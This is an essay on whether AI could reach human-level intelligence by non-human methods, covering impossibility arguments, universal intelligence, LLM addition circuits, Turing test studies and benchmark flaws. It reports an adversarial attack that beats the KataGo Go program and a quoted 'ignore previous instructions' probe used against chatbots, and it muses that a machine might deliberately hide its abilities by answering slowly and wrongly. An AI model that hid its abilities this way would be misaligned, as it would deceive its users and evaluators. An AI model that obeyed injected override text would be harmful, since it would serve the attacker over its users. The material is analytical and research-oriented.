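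The disappointments Dreyfus reported in 1965 came from very different tasks. But many of the programs relied on rules their programmers wrote by hand, and all of them ran on computers far slower than a modern phone. If a shortage of computing power was holding them all back, their failures were not independent.

A method that fails at one scale may also work at a larger one. Researchers trained neural networks to read handwritten digits in the late 1980s, but for years afterwards such networks made little progress on the harder problem of recognizing ordinary photographs. A critic could reasonably have concluded that they had failed at it. The network that did so well on ImageNet in 2012 was of the same general kind, but much larger and trained on far more pictures. The earlier failures were evidence only about small networks trained on little data.

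### What a general proof would have to forbid

A general proof would make it unnecessary to rule out routes one by one, but it has to specify what programs can't do. It could be a proof that no program can perform a certain task by any method, for example holding a sensible conversation for an hour. That would exclude every route, so the argument wouldn't need the premise that only one method can work. But if a machine later performed the task, we would know that the proof contained a mistake or relied on a false assumption.

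In 1934 the French entomologist Antoine Magnan reported a calculation which implied that insects can't fly. The usual explanation for the error is that the calculation treated insects' wings like the fixed wings of an aeroplane, so it ruled out only that method of flying and not the one insects use.

The other option is to argue only that no program can be like a person in some particular respect. A proof might show that no program can go through the same processes as a brain, or agree with an ideal mathematician about every arithmetical statement. No machine's success at ordinary tasks could refute this. But the proof wouldn't rule out a machine that differs from people in that respect and performs just as well, so the only-way premise still needs separate support.

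Anyone who tries to give a general proof of the only-way premise, that no other method could match human intelligence, faces this dilemma. Lucas and Penrose's argument, if sound, would rule out a machine that is like a human mind. So would Landgrebe and Smith's claim that no machine can be a complex system. Landgrebe and Smith also say that no machine can cope with the world as well as people do. That would rule out a machine that performs as well as a person, but it doesn't follow from their claim about complex systems.

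Van Rooij and colleagues chose to rule out a level of performance, and a very modest one. Under their theorem, no fast method can produce a program that does even slightly better than chance. Guerzhoy's example of ImageNet is so damaging because the same proof would rule out success there too. He says that either the definition of the problem doesn't capture what "intractable" should mean, the proof is flawed, or neural networks have succeeded at an intractable task. He accepts that the last is remotely possible for ImageNet, but not for sorting pictures by their average brightness.

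Van Rooij and colleagues expect people to point to impressive AI systems as counterexamples to the theorem. They reply that anyone who thinks an AI is very human-like isn't testing it critically enough, and that rigorous tests show it behaving differently from people. Such tests have exposed many exaggerated claims. But a machine can behave differently from people and still do a task as well as they do. If the reply is only about differences, it supports the claim that machines aren't human-like but not the claim that they can't reach the human level.

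An argument can validly conclude that no program can perform a certain task, whatever method it uses. Turing, for example, proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually halt. A proof that no program can do a good doctor's job would likewise be a complete argument against machine doctors, even if nobody showed that doctors rely on intuition.

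### Whether a test could ever show open-ended ability

The best answer to the dilemma is that human performance is open-ended. People can cope with whatever comes up, including situations nobody has met before. Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence in roughly this way, and van Rooij and colleagues say that abilities such as language and reasoning apply to a range of situations that is unbounded in principle. Any test has a limited number of questions, so a machine might pass every test anyone sets and still lack the ability that the proof rules out.

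This is a good reason not to be too impressed by success in a narrow test. Winning a thousand games of chess is no evidence of how a machine would handle a kitchen fire. And no finite test can prove a claim about an unlimited number of situations.

But nobody has tested people in an unlimited number of situations either. We let doctors treat patients after a few years of training and a limited number of exams, although they will later see cases that none of the exams covered. If finite evidence can show that people cope with new situations, it can show the same about a machine. Otherwise, we don't know that people have this ability, and the argument can't use it as a premise.

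Examiners can also use a finite test to estimate how often a machine fails. Suppose they choose 300 situations at random from a large collection, and the machine handles all of them well. If it failed in 1% of the collection, it would have only about a 5% chance of handling all 300 well (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05), so the examiners can be fairly confident that it fails in less than 1% of the collection. They can't be equally confident about kinds of situation the collection leaves out. To learn about those, they have to keep adding new kinds, preferably ones that arose after the machine was built, and compare its results with those of people who find them equally unfamiliar.

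After each success, a critic may still say that the test wasn't open-ended enough. This could be fair the first few times. But if no possible result would change the critic's mind, the claim that machines can't cope is no longer a prediction about what they will do.

### The comparison with perpetual motion

Landgrebe and Smith liken the impossibility of AGI to the impossibility of a perpetual motion machine. The comparison suits their argument because physicists don't need to inspect each new design. By the law of conservation of energy, a machine that has returned to its starting state can't have given out more energy than it took in. This holds whether the machine uses weights, magnets or water wheels, so the law, like Euler's proof, rules out a performance by any method.

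Two AGI researchers, Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel, had already rejected this comparison in 2007. In a passage Rapaport quotes, they wrote that well-established physical laws strongly imply that perpetual motion is impossible, whereas AGI "appears by all known science to be quite possible". They called it "merely an engineering problem", though a very difficult one. Rapaport agrees that the two cases differ. He thinks Landgrebe and Smith's arguments support only the claim that AGI is so difficult that it might as well be impossible.

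He is right that Landgrebe and Smith have no equivalent of the conservation of energy. The limits they take from physics concern what people can model mathematically, not what a machine can do. Nobody has ever found a perpetual motion machine in nature, but people do have human-level capability, and Landgrebe and Smith agree that people are physical systems. No law of physics could therefore forbid that capability altogether.

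But Pennachin and Goertzel's reply also doesn't prove that a digital computer could have human-level capability. The existence of brains shows only that physics allows it in a brain. And although no known law forbids AGI, it doesn't follow that anyone knows how to build one, or even that anyone could.

Landgrebe and Smith could draw a better argument from the history of perpetual motion than from the law of conservation of energy. In 1775, some seventy years before physicists established that law, the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine proposals for perpetual motion machines. The academicians relied on the mechanics of their time and on a long record of failure, and they were right. Inventors had tried many different designs, and every machine had eventually stopped, even if better workmanship kept it running a little longer.

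Evidence of this kind could in principle support the only-way premise if many attempts by different methods all stalled at about the same point, however much their makers improved them. In 1972 Dreyfus thought chess programs had reached such a point, but they kept improving until one beat the world champion.

### Who has to prove what

People on each side of the dispute often assume that the other side has to prove its case. How much either side has to prove depends on whether it claims that no program will ever emulate human intelligence, that one could, or that one soon will.

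"Never" is the hardest claim to justify, because it covers every program that anyone will ever write. Rapaport's demand for a logical or mathematical proof is reasonable if the claim is about computability, but "never" doesn't always require one. We can be sure that nobody will ever run a mile in one minute because we know enough about muscles, bones and air resistance. Someone who says that no program will ever reach the human level needs either a proof or equally good knowledge of programs. A record of failures might justify calling such a program unlikely, but if it lowered your estimate of the chance that a route exists from 50% to 26%, it wouldn't justify saying "never".

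"Possible" has a weak sense and a strong one. Rapaport defends the weak sense when he says that nobody has yet found a reason in logic or mathematics why AI must fail. He adds that this doesn't mean AI will succeed. To defend this position, he only has to find a fault in each argument for impossibility. But he also can address only the existing arguments, and someone may yet think of a better one. In the strong sense, "possible" means that there is a program with human-level capability that people could find. Finding faults in other people's proofs isn't enough to support that claim, which needs a positive reason, such as a working machine or an argument about what brains do.

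A claim that human-level AI will arrive soon needs evidence about particular methods, how fast they are improving and what they cost. Van Rooij and colleagues borrow the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes no bread". They also argue that anyone who calls human-level AI inevitable has to prove that a feasible procedure for building it exists and that they have it. That is a reasonable demand if the claim is "inevitable", but too strict if the claim is "probably within twenty years". In 1961 nobody could prove that people would walk on the moon by the end of the decade, but a rocket had already carried a man into orbit, which was a good reason to take the idea seriously.

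Forecasters also reason by elimination when they find an answer to each known obstacle and conclude that none remain. They may have missed some obstacles, just as their opponents may have missed some routes. Simon's 1957 forecast about computer chess was off by thirty years, although he knew as much about chess programs as almost anyone alive at the time.

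## The reply that a different method could have the same power

Pointing out that a list of possible methods is incomplete doesn't show that any of the missing methods would work. People who think that a different method could match human intelligence have therefore looked for positive reasons to believe it. Some compare thinking with flying, and others define intelligence without mentioning human beings.

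### Turing's question

Turing raised this possibility in 1950 as an objection to his own test. A man who tried to pass for a computer would fail because his arithmetic would be too slow and inaccurate, and it seems just as unfair to make a computer pass for a man. Turing asked whether machines might do something that ought to be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does". He thought this objection was very strong, but said it needn't trouble us if a machine does well in the test anyway.

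So Turing used the question to limit what a machine's failure would show. The question doesn't imply that any machine can think in another way, and he didn't claim that it does.

A machine can also win the game by inhuman methods if it hides them. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The witness waits about thirty seconds and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing doesn't comment on the mistake, but a machine that had found the right answer in a thousandth of a second would have good reason to wait and then give a wrong one.

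Machines can differ from people in their materials as well as in the steps they follow. Turing pointed out that the Analytical Engine, which Charles Babbage planned in the nineteenth century but never completed, would have been a digital computer even though it used wheels and cards. He concluded that the use of electricity in both brains and modern computers is a superficial similarity. But changing the material doesn't change the method, because a computer made of brass wheels follows the same steps as an electronic one running the same program.

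### The comparison with flight

The usual example of a different method is the aeroplane. Kenneth Ford and Patrick Hayes, for instance, used it in a 1998 article, *On Computational Wings*, to argue that AI researchers shouldn't aim to imitate people.

In 1850 every creature that flew under its own power flapped its wings. Someone could have argued that powered flight depends on flapping, that no machine can flap as a bird does, and that therefore no machine heavier than air will ever fly. It was fair to doubt that a machine could flap like a bird, since engineers still find it hard to build a flapping machine of any useful size. But a bird's wings do two jobs, holding the bird up and pushing it forward. In 1799 the English engineer George Cayley had already drawn a flying machine that separated these jobs, with a fixed wing to hold it up and paddles to push it along. The Wright brothers'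 aeroplane of 1903 did the same, with propellers instead of paddles.

This is a good answer to anyone who argues that because people think by means of F, F is the only way to achieve human intelligence. The same inference fails for flight, since every known flyer once flapped its wings, but flapping turned out to be unnecessary.

But aeroplanes didn't do without everything that birds rely on. The lift on the wings of a gliding gull or an airliner is

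L = ½ρv²SC

where ρ is the density of the air, v is the speed, S is the area of the wings and C depends mainly on their shape and angle. If the speed doubles and nothing else changes, the lift is four times as great, for the gull as for the airliner. So a defender of the only-way premise can say that F is like lift, not like flapping. Dreyfus could have said this about the sense of relevance. We can tell lift from flapping because we have a theory of flight, but nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence, so the comparison can't tell us which features of human thought are optional.

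Aircraft also can't do everything that birds do. They overtook birds in speed and load long ago, but no aircraft can match everything a sparrow does with its wings in a day, and an airliner can't land on a twig, catch a fly or find its own fuel. Human-level capability is closer to the sparrow's standard, because it depends on the range of things a system can do. Flight is therefore an example of a different method with more power in some respects and less in others, which doesn't quite support the reply.

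### The space of possible minds

In a 1984 paper, *The structure of the space of possible minds*, the computer scientist Aaron Sloman proposed studying human minds as one kind among many. "Clearly there is not just one sort of mind," he wrote (quoted in Ball 2022, *The Book of Minds*). Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, explains that Sloman's phrase "the space of possible minds" includes minds that evolved on Earth, extraterrestrial minds, minds that could have evolved but never did, and any artificial minds we might build.

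Sloman thought it fruitless to divide the world into things that have the essence of mind and things that lack it. He preferred to compare systems in detail, which he expected to reveal "not two but many extremes" (quoted in Mind Matters, 2022). If he is right, it is a mistake to look for a single ingredient F that separates human intelligence from everything else.

Sloman later distinguished designs from niches, by which he meant sets of requirements. He didn't expect there to be one "right" design, because different designs can succeed in different ways, each with its own trade-offs. Bats and nightjars, for example, both catch insects in mid-air in poor light, but bats find them by echoes and nightjars by sight.

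Some niches may not have room for several designs. An insect's eye is a cluster of tiny lenses, each pointing in a slightly different direction, while a human eye has one large lens. The insect's design works very well for a fly, but an eye of that kind would have to be at least a metre across to see as sharply as a person's. Octopuses, which need sharp sight, have single-lens eyes that evolved separately from ours. Two methods can therefore be equally good at a modest level even though only one is practical at a higher level. A defender of the only-way premise could argue that the same is true of thinking.

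In *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness*, Sloman presents the "space of possible minds" as a programme of research into what different minds can do and how they do it. Researchers still have to find out whether any program can fill the human niche.

### Intelligence as performance

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to define intelligence in a way that applies equally to people, animals and machines. Informally, they wrote that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", where an agent is anything that takes in information and chooses actions. At each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action.

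In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. The observation is how the coins land, and the reward is a dollar for a right guess and nothing for a wrong one. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time, while none and two are each right a quarter of the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will eventually notice and change its guess.

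To get a single score, Legg and Hutter add up the agent's results in all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ,π)

Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence, π is the agent and μ is an environment. The sum covers every environment whose behaviour, including the probabilities of chance events, a program could compute and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(μ,π) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simpler environments count more.

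The weights are meant to favour agents that use Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, but it gives 58 when k is 5. Legg and Hutter think it is intelligent to bet on 10. This reliance on Occam's razor is the most disputable part of the definition. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

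The table uses invented lengths and results to illustrate how the weights work. One agent is a computer that can only play chess. The other is a simple learner that remembers its last few turns and looks two turns ahead. In the first environment, the agent gets a reward whenever it does something different from last time. In the second, it can rest at the bottom of a slide for a small reward, or climb up for no reward and get a larger one on the way down.

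| Environment | Length K | Weight | Learner's result | Chess computer's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Slide | 8 bits | 1/256 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Chess | 20 bits | about 1/1,000,000 | 0 | 1 |

The learner scores about 0.027 and the chess computer about 0.000001. Legg and Hutter also rank Deep Blue very low. They point out that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reprogrammed it.

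The formula doesn't refer to how the agent works. Legg and Hutter say they don't care whether an agent "looks intelligent on the inside", and they would give a high score even to an impossibly large look-up table if it performed well. So we can define intelligence without making human likeness part of it. But a definition can't settle the dispute, because someone who believes that only agents with F can do well in many environments could accept the whole formula and predict that no program will ever get a high score.

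A machine could also outscore every human being without having human-level capability. An environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a weight of about 10^-301, and the world in which people bring up children and run shops presumably takes far more bits. Doing slightly better in simple environments could therefore outweigh being unable to run a shop. Legg and Hutter wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialized for handling information from human senses. To measure human-level capability, we would have to give more weight to the things people do. The definition would then use people as the standard for what a machine has to achieve, though not for how it achieves it.

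In their 2021 paper, Landgrebe and Smith make a different objection, that the definitions of intelligence by Hutter and others are too weak to capture even what we mean when we call an insect intelligent. Rewards are an artificial device, and Legg and Hutter admit that the universe itself doesn't define them for particular agents. They say that a more accurate scheme would have a separate goal system that judges the state of the world and rewards the agent accordingly. Animals already have something like this goal system, but a machine's designers have to supply one.

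Landgrebe and Smith may be right that collecting rewards is not enough for intelligence, but a machine trained with rewards could still have human-level capability.

### A perfect agent that no computer can run

The formula grew out of Hutter's earlier work on AIXI, an imaginary agent that has the highest possible score. At each turn AIXI does the following:

1. It considers every environment in the sum and works out how probable each one is, given its weight and everything that has happened so far.
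2. For each action it could take, it works out all the ways in which things might go from there, and how likely they are.
3. It chooses the action with the highest expected total of future rewards.

AIXI works nothing like a person. It has no body, upbringing or common sense, yet Hutter proved that it eventually performs as well as possible in every environment where a general agent can do so.

AIXI isn't a program, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity. If one could, someone could write a slightly longer program that goes through all strings of symbols in order and prints the first whose complexity is more than a million bits. But this program would be much shorter than a million bits, and since it prints the string, the string's complexity can't be more than a million bits. Even if a program could compute Kolmogorov complexity, the second step would take far too much computation.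 With ten possible actions and ten possible perceptions at each turn, the next twenty turns could go in 10^40 ways.

AIXI is therefore no counterexample to the claim that no program can match human intelligence. No program can be the ideal agent in this theory. Programs can approximate it, and some have learned simple games that way, but the theory doesn't determine how good an approximation is practical. The measure is also hard to use. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, say that it is only asymptotically computable: a program can get closer and closer to the true score, but there is no way to tell how close it is.

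Legg and Hutter also say that if someone proved that no feasible machine can score above a certain limit, and people scored above it, then humans would have some uncomputable element that affects their performance in practice. They knew of no such result. Their description is useful because it states what Lucas and Penrose would need to show in terms of what people and machines can achieve, rather than whether a machine resembles an ideal mathematician.

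### Building something other than a computer

In *The Singularity* (2010), Chalmers discussed the idea that machines more intelligent than people might design machines more intelligent still. He answered Lucas, Penrose and Dreyfus by pointing out that this idea doesn't require that an AI be a classical computer, "or even that it be a computational system at all". Penrose believes that the brain is a physical system that uses quantum processes no algorithm can capture. If he is right, engineers might build a device that uses those processes too. Similarly, if Dreyfus is right that the brain doesn't work by following rules for manipulating symbols, engineers might build something that works as the brain does.

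This version of the reply proposes a different machine that keeps the human ingredient, while the others propose a different method for a computer. Geometry has a similar case. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that no construction with a compass and an unmarked ruler can divide every angle into three equal parts. But Archimedes had already shown how to do it with two marks on the ruler. His method doesn't refute Wantzel's proof, because it uses a tool that the proof doesn't cover.

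In his answer to Penrose, Chalmers likewise does not challenge the conclusion about programs and denies only that it extends to all machines. That was enough for his purpose, but it does not support the expectation that digital computers will reach the human level. Lucas had anticipated a similar reply in 1961. He said that if someone made a machine so complicated that his argument no longer applied to it, it would no longer be a machine for the purposes of the discussion, and its maker would have created a mind.

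The answer to Dreyfus is different because one of Chalmers's examples of a process without symbolic rules is a neural network, and a neural network that runs on a digital computer is a program. If such a network could do what the brain does, Dreyfus's barrier premise would be false and nobody would need another kind of machine.

Engineers can't necessarily reproduce what nature does. The sun has fused hydrogen for over four billion years, but no power station runs on fusion yet, although physicists have worked on fusion reactors since the 1950s. The process in Penrose's argument would be even harder to reproduce, because nobody has identified it. Legg and Hutter observe that a computer could simulate every law of standard physics given enough time. If the brain obeys only such laws, Chalmers's reply to Penrose is unnecessary, because programs can then reproduce every physical process in the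 brain.

### Only one example

One objection to every version of the reply is that the human brain is the only thing we know of with general intelligence. We have never seen another method work, so it may seem safest to assume that none exists.

But we can't learn from a single example which of its features matter. People have both general intelligence and warm blood, but that doesn't show that intelligence requires warm blood. To find out what is necessary, we need to compare different cases, such as other animals. Birds and mammals last had a common ancestor over 300 million years ago, and birds lack the six-layered sheet of cells that covers most of a mammal's brain. Yet crows make tools, and in some experiments they solve problems about as well as great apes. So quite different anatomy can support similar abilities, though crows aren't evidence that these abilities are possible without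 neurons, because they have neurons too.

Evolution can produce only designs that can grow and whose intermediate stages can all survive and reproduce. No animal travels on wheels, for example, although carts work very well. That evolution has produced so many designs and reached the human level only once is therefore weak evidence that a different method could not reach it.

As the objection says, trying a different method is riskier than copying a brain, which is a design known to work. Chalmers also offers an argument from evolution that would give some assurance that another method can succeed. Evolution produced human intelligence without planning, so engineers, who can plan ahead, ought to be able to produce it too. The argument doesn't require them to use the same design. Its weakness is that intelligent beings would find that evolution had succeeded on their own planet even if it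 had failed on a billion others, so our existence is little evidence of how hard intelligence is to produce.

### From many skills to a general one

Another objection is that a collection of narrow skills may not amount to a general one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of MYCIN, a program that diagnosed blood infections almost as well as human experts but could do nothing else. It applied rules that its makers had gathered by interviewing experts. Even if every human skill can be matched by some program using its own method, it doesn't follow that any one program can match them all.

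An engineer could put a thousand such programs into one computer and add another to choose between them, but this would be enough only if life consisted of separate tasks. Someone who runs a restaurant has to cook, keep accounts, calm an angry customer and notice that the new waiter is unwell, and each of these affects how she should do the others. With a thousand skills there are nearly half a million pairs and over 160 million groups of three. Nobody could write a separate program for each combination, so the machine would need a general way of combining its skills.

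This is a good objection to anyone who expects to defend the reply one skill at a time. Each success refutes the claim that only the human method works for that skill, but the argument against human-level programs is about the whole range of human skills. The objection shows that a machine needs generality, but not that it must achieve generality in the human way. The learner in the table is more general than the chess computer but no more like a person.

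### What "might" is worth

Critics can also object that it is too easy to say another method might work. Someone could say the same about making gold in a kitchen. If that reply were always good, nobody could ever show that anything is impossible.

The reply works only against an argument that leaves some methods out. Wantzel's proof covers every construction with a compass and an unmarked ruler, so suggesting that an untried one might succeed doesn't answer it. Even when the reply works, it doesn't show how likely another method is to succeed, so a forecast that programs will reach the human level needs separate evidence.

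In his 1950 paper, Turing both answered objections to thinking machines and made a forecast, but he kept the two separate. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of picking out the machine after five minutes. He called beliefs like this conjectures, and said they do no harm as long as it is clear which statements are proved facts. In 2000, judges at the Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on his test, could still identify the machines every time. The failure of his forecast did not weaken his answers to the objections.

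## What present AI systems show about the reply

Machines were about twenty-five years late in reaching the mark Turing set for 2000. This success supports the reply only if the machines used a different method from people. And a machine that does well in a short conversation may still fail at most of what people do. So we need to know how present systems work and how wide a range of tasks they can handle.

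### How language models add

Nobody programs a large language model with a method for addition. It develops one during training, and researchers have to find out what it is. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by their employer, Anthropic, works out 36 + 59.

A child who adds in columns starts with 6 + 9 = 15, writes down the 5, carries the 1, and then adds 3 + 5 + 1 to get 9. In Haiku, two calculations run side by side:

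1. One part of the network combines "about 36" with "about 60" and produces a rough total, about 92.
2. Another part responds to the last digits, 6 and 9, and settles that the total ends in 5. Training has stored this fact in the network, much as people memorize their tables.
3. Later parts combine the two results. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

Haiku does not carry the 1, so it gets the child's answer without emulating the child. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, its reply described carrying the 1. It had learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, and had learned to add separately.

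To trace these steps, the researchers built a more readable stand-in for the network out of "features", each of which tends to respond to something recognizable. They then altered features in Haiku itself to see whether its answers changed as expected. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active in unexpected contexts, such as a list of scientific references where Haiku had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers substituted the feature for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Haiku therefore uses the same arithmetic in very different settings. But Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it misses most of what happens in the network.

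Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a stranger method in three other models. These models represent a number partly by its size and partly by its position on four circular dials, with 2, 5, 10 and 100 marks. Mathematically, the network's state for a number a is a combination of

a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

On the ten-mark dial each step of one is a turn of 36 degrees, so 36 ends up at mark 6, along with 16 and 26. Adding two numbers amounts to adding their turns. For 36 + 59 this gives:

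| Dial | Turn for 36 | Turn for 59 | Combined turn | What it implies about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 marks | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |
| 5 marks | 72° | 288° | 360°, the same as 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 marks | 216° | 324° | 540°, the same as 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 marks | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95, or 195 |

The hundred-mark dial and a rough idea of size are not enough, because the dial's marks are only 3.6 degrees apart and a small error would turn 95 into 94 or 96. The two-mark dial places neighbouring numbers half a turn apart, so they are hard to confuse.

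To test whether the models use the dials, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave them an addition problem, replaced the state for the first number with the state their formula gives for a different number, and found that the output shifted towards the new sum. They couldn't isolate the step that combines the turns, but they suspect it uses the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. They also cite researchers who think language models add with a collection of rules of thumb rather than one definite algorithm.

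The sums in this experiment only involved numbers up to 99, and GPT-J, the oldest of the three models, still got about one in five wrong. Pocket calculators, which work in binary, are more accurate and also add differently from people, so it was already clear that there are other ways to add. In the language models, though, training found a method that no engineer had designed. This matters because Landgrebe and Smith and van Rooij and colleagues mainly deny that anyone could find a suitable program. But addition is a very small part of what that program would have to do.

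### Go without human teachers

Go is a better example of a different method with more power. In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which had learned partly from records of human games, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, began with the rules and random moves and learned only by playing against itself. After three days of training, it won all 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee.

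DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. This network was better at predicting human experts' moves, but the self-taught one played better. The stronger Go program was therefore the one that resembled human players less.

KataGo, a freely available Go program that also learned through self-play, is stronger than any human player but has a weakness that people don't share. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to attack it. The attacker plays badly enough to lose to amateurs, but it beat KataGo in over 97% of games. It lets KataGo surround a group of its stones, then slowly surrounds the ring KataGo has made. KataGo plays as if the ring were safe until it is too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a bot running KataGo,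 without a computer's help.

Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One version of KataGo had trained on positions of this type, another went through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a third used a different kind of network. The defences helped against the known attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

A person who had lost a ring of stones this way would be on guard in the next game. KataGo doesn't learn between games, so the same trick works again. A different method can therefore match or exceed the human one in ordinary play and still fail badly in situations that an average player would handle. How much this matters depends on how often such situations arise. They are rare when both opponents are just trying to play good Go, but an opponent who knows about them can create one in every game. People also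 have blind spots, which conjurors exploit, but they are different from KataGo's.

### Passing for a person

A conversation can turn to any subject, so it requires a wider range of abilities than a program that only plays Go has. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran Turing's game in its original form. Each interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, and had five minutes to decide which was the person. The 284 participants, who were students and paid volunteers, played 1,023 games. In some games the language model was instructed to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist. They later ran a 15-minute version with another 205 people, using GPT-5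 in place of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn.

The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the person. Guessing would give 50%.

| Machine | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
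| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | not tested |

Turing predicted that interrogators would be right no more than 70% of the time. When GPT-4.5 was given a persona, they were right 27% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

This is awkward evidence for the reply, because a model wins the game by resembling a person. The persona instructions presumably didn't make GPT-4.5 any more capable, yet they doubled its success. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some of their most accurate verdicts relied on a witness not knowing something any AI would know. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models won by making mistakes as a person would. People had to tell the models how to appear human, and Bergen says they may lack "the ability to figure out what it would take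 to appear human-like".

The result is more directly relevant to Landgrebe and Smith's claim that nobody could collect enough examples to train a program for real conversation. In the 15-minute conversations, which were typically 22 messages long, programs trained on examples conversed well enough that interrogators couldn't reliably pick out the person.

Penrose's prediction that sensitive enough questioning will eventually expose a computer is still open, because these interrogators were not experts and had at most 15 minutes. Those who typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions did best, but few tried it. An expert with a few hours might catch every one of these models, but whether that showed a lack of understanding would depend on what gave them away. Being caught for reciting the kings of Denmark too quickly, for example, would not be evidence that a model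 lacks understanding.

### What a score can hide

Most claims about the abilities of AI systems rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule. In the second half of their October 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith argue that benchmark scores don't show general ability.

One reason is contamination, which occurs when a test's answers are in the training data. A language model will probably answer correctly if you ask it what "pen" means in Bar-Hillel's sentence about the toy box, but linguists have been reprinting that example for over sixty years, so the model may be repeating what they wrote. Landgrebe and Smith cite a study in which commercial models could guess a multiple-choice option that the experimenters had hidden, even when that option was wrong. It is hard to see how a model could do this unless the question was in its training data. They also cite a review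 of 55 studies which concluded that no method of detecting contamination works reliably in all conditions.

Tests can also be faulty. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, was a standard measure until February 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on it. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. They also found that leading models could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Landgrebe and Smith treat these findings as part of the same case, but memorized solutions make scores too high, while tests that reject correct programs make them too low. A program that solved every problem except the roughly 82 faulty ones would score about 84%, and the best systems were already scoring around 80%.

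Developers can also tune a system to the test. On Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, some companies privately tested many versions and published only the best result. Even if the versions were equally good, one would get a high score by luck. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being good when people make it their target.

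Landgrebe and Smith write that flawed benchmarks weaken the case for general intelligence in machines but provide no case against its possibility. They predict that machines will fail on problems that testers keep out of the training data, keep replacing and make hard to tune for, because machines can't cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". (Tokens are words or pieces of words.) Taken literally, the quoted claim is false, because chatbots answer sensibly even though most long sentences that people type to them are new. But it may be true of new kinds of problem.

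They think *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues, already confirms the prediction. Shojaee and colleagues gave language models puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which you move a stack of discs from one peg to another without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The models did well with a few discs and failed completely with more. But the puzzle appears in many programming textbooks, so novelty can't explain the failure. With ten discs the solution takes 1,023 moves, and most people would slip up too writing them all out. Critics also noticed that some of the paper's river-crossing puzzles had no solution.

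### Tests with unseen tasks

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released a test called ARC-AGI-3, which is closer to what Landgrebe and Smith ask for. Each task is a small game on a grid, without instructions, so the player has to try things to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The foundation doesn't publish the games it uses for official scores. People can solve all of them, and a system's score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people.

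When the test came out, the best score by a leading model was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September, as the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The same page also lists a score of 99.9% for Astra. The two Astra scores differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and manages its record of what has happened so far. The lower score used the foundation's standard harness, and the higher one used features OpenAI designed for managing long records.

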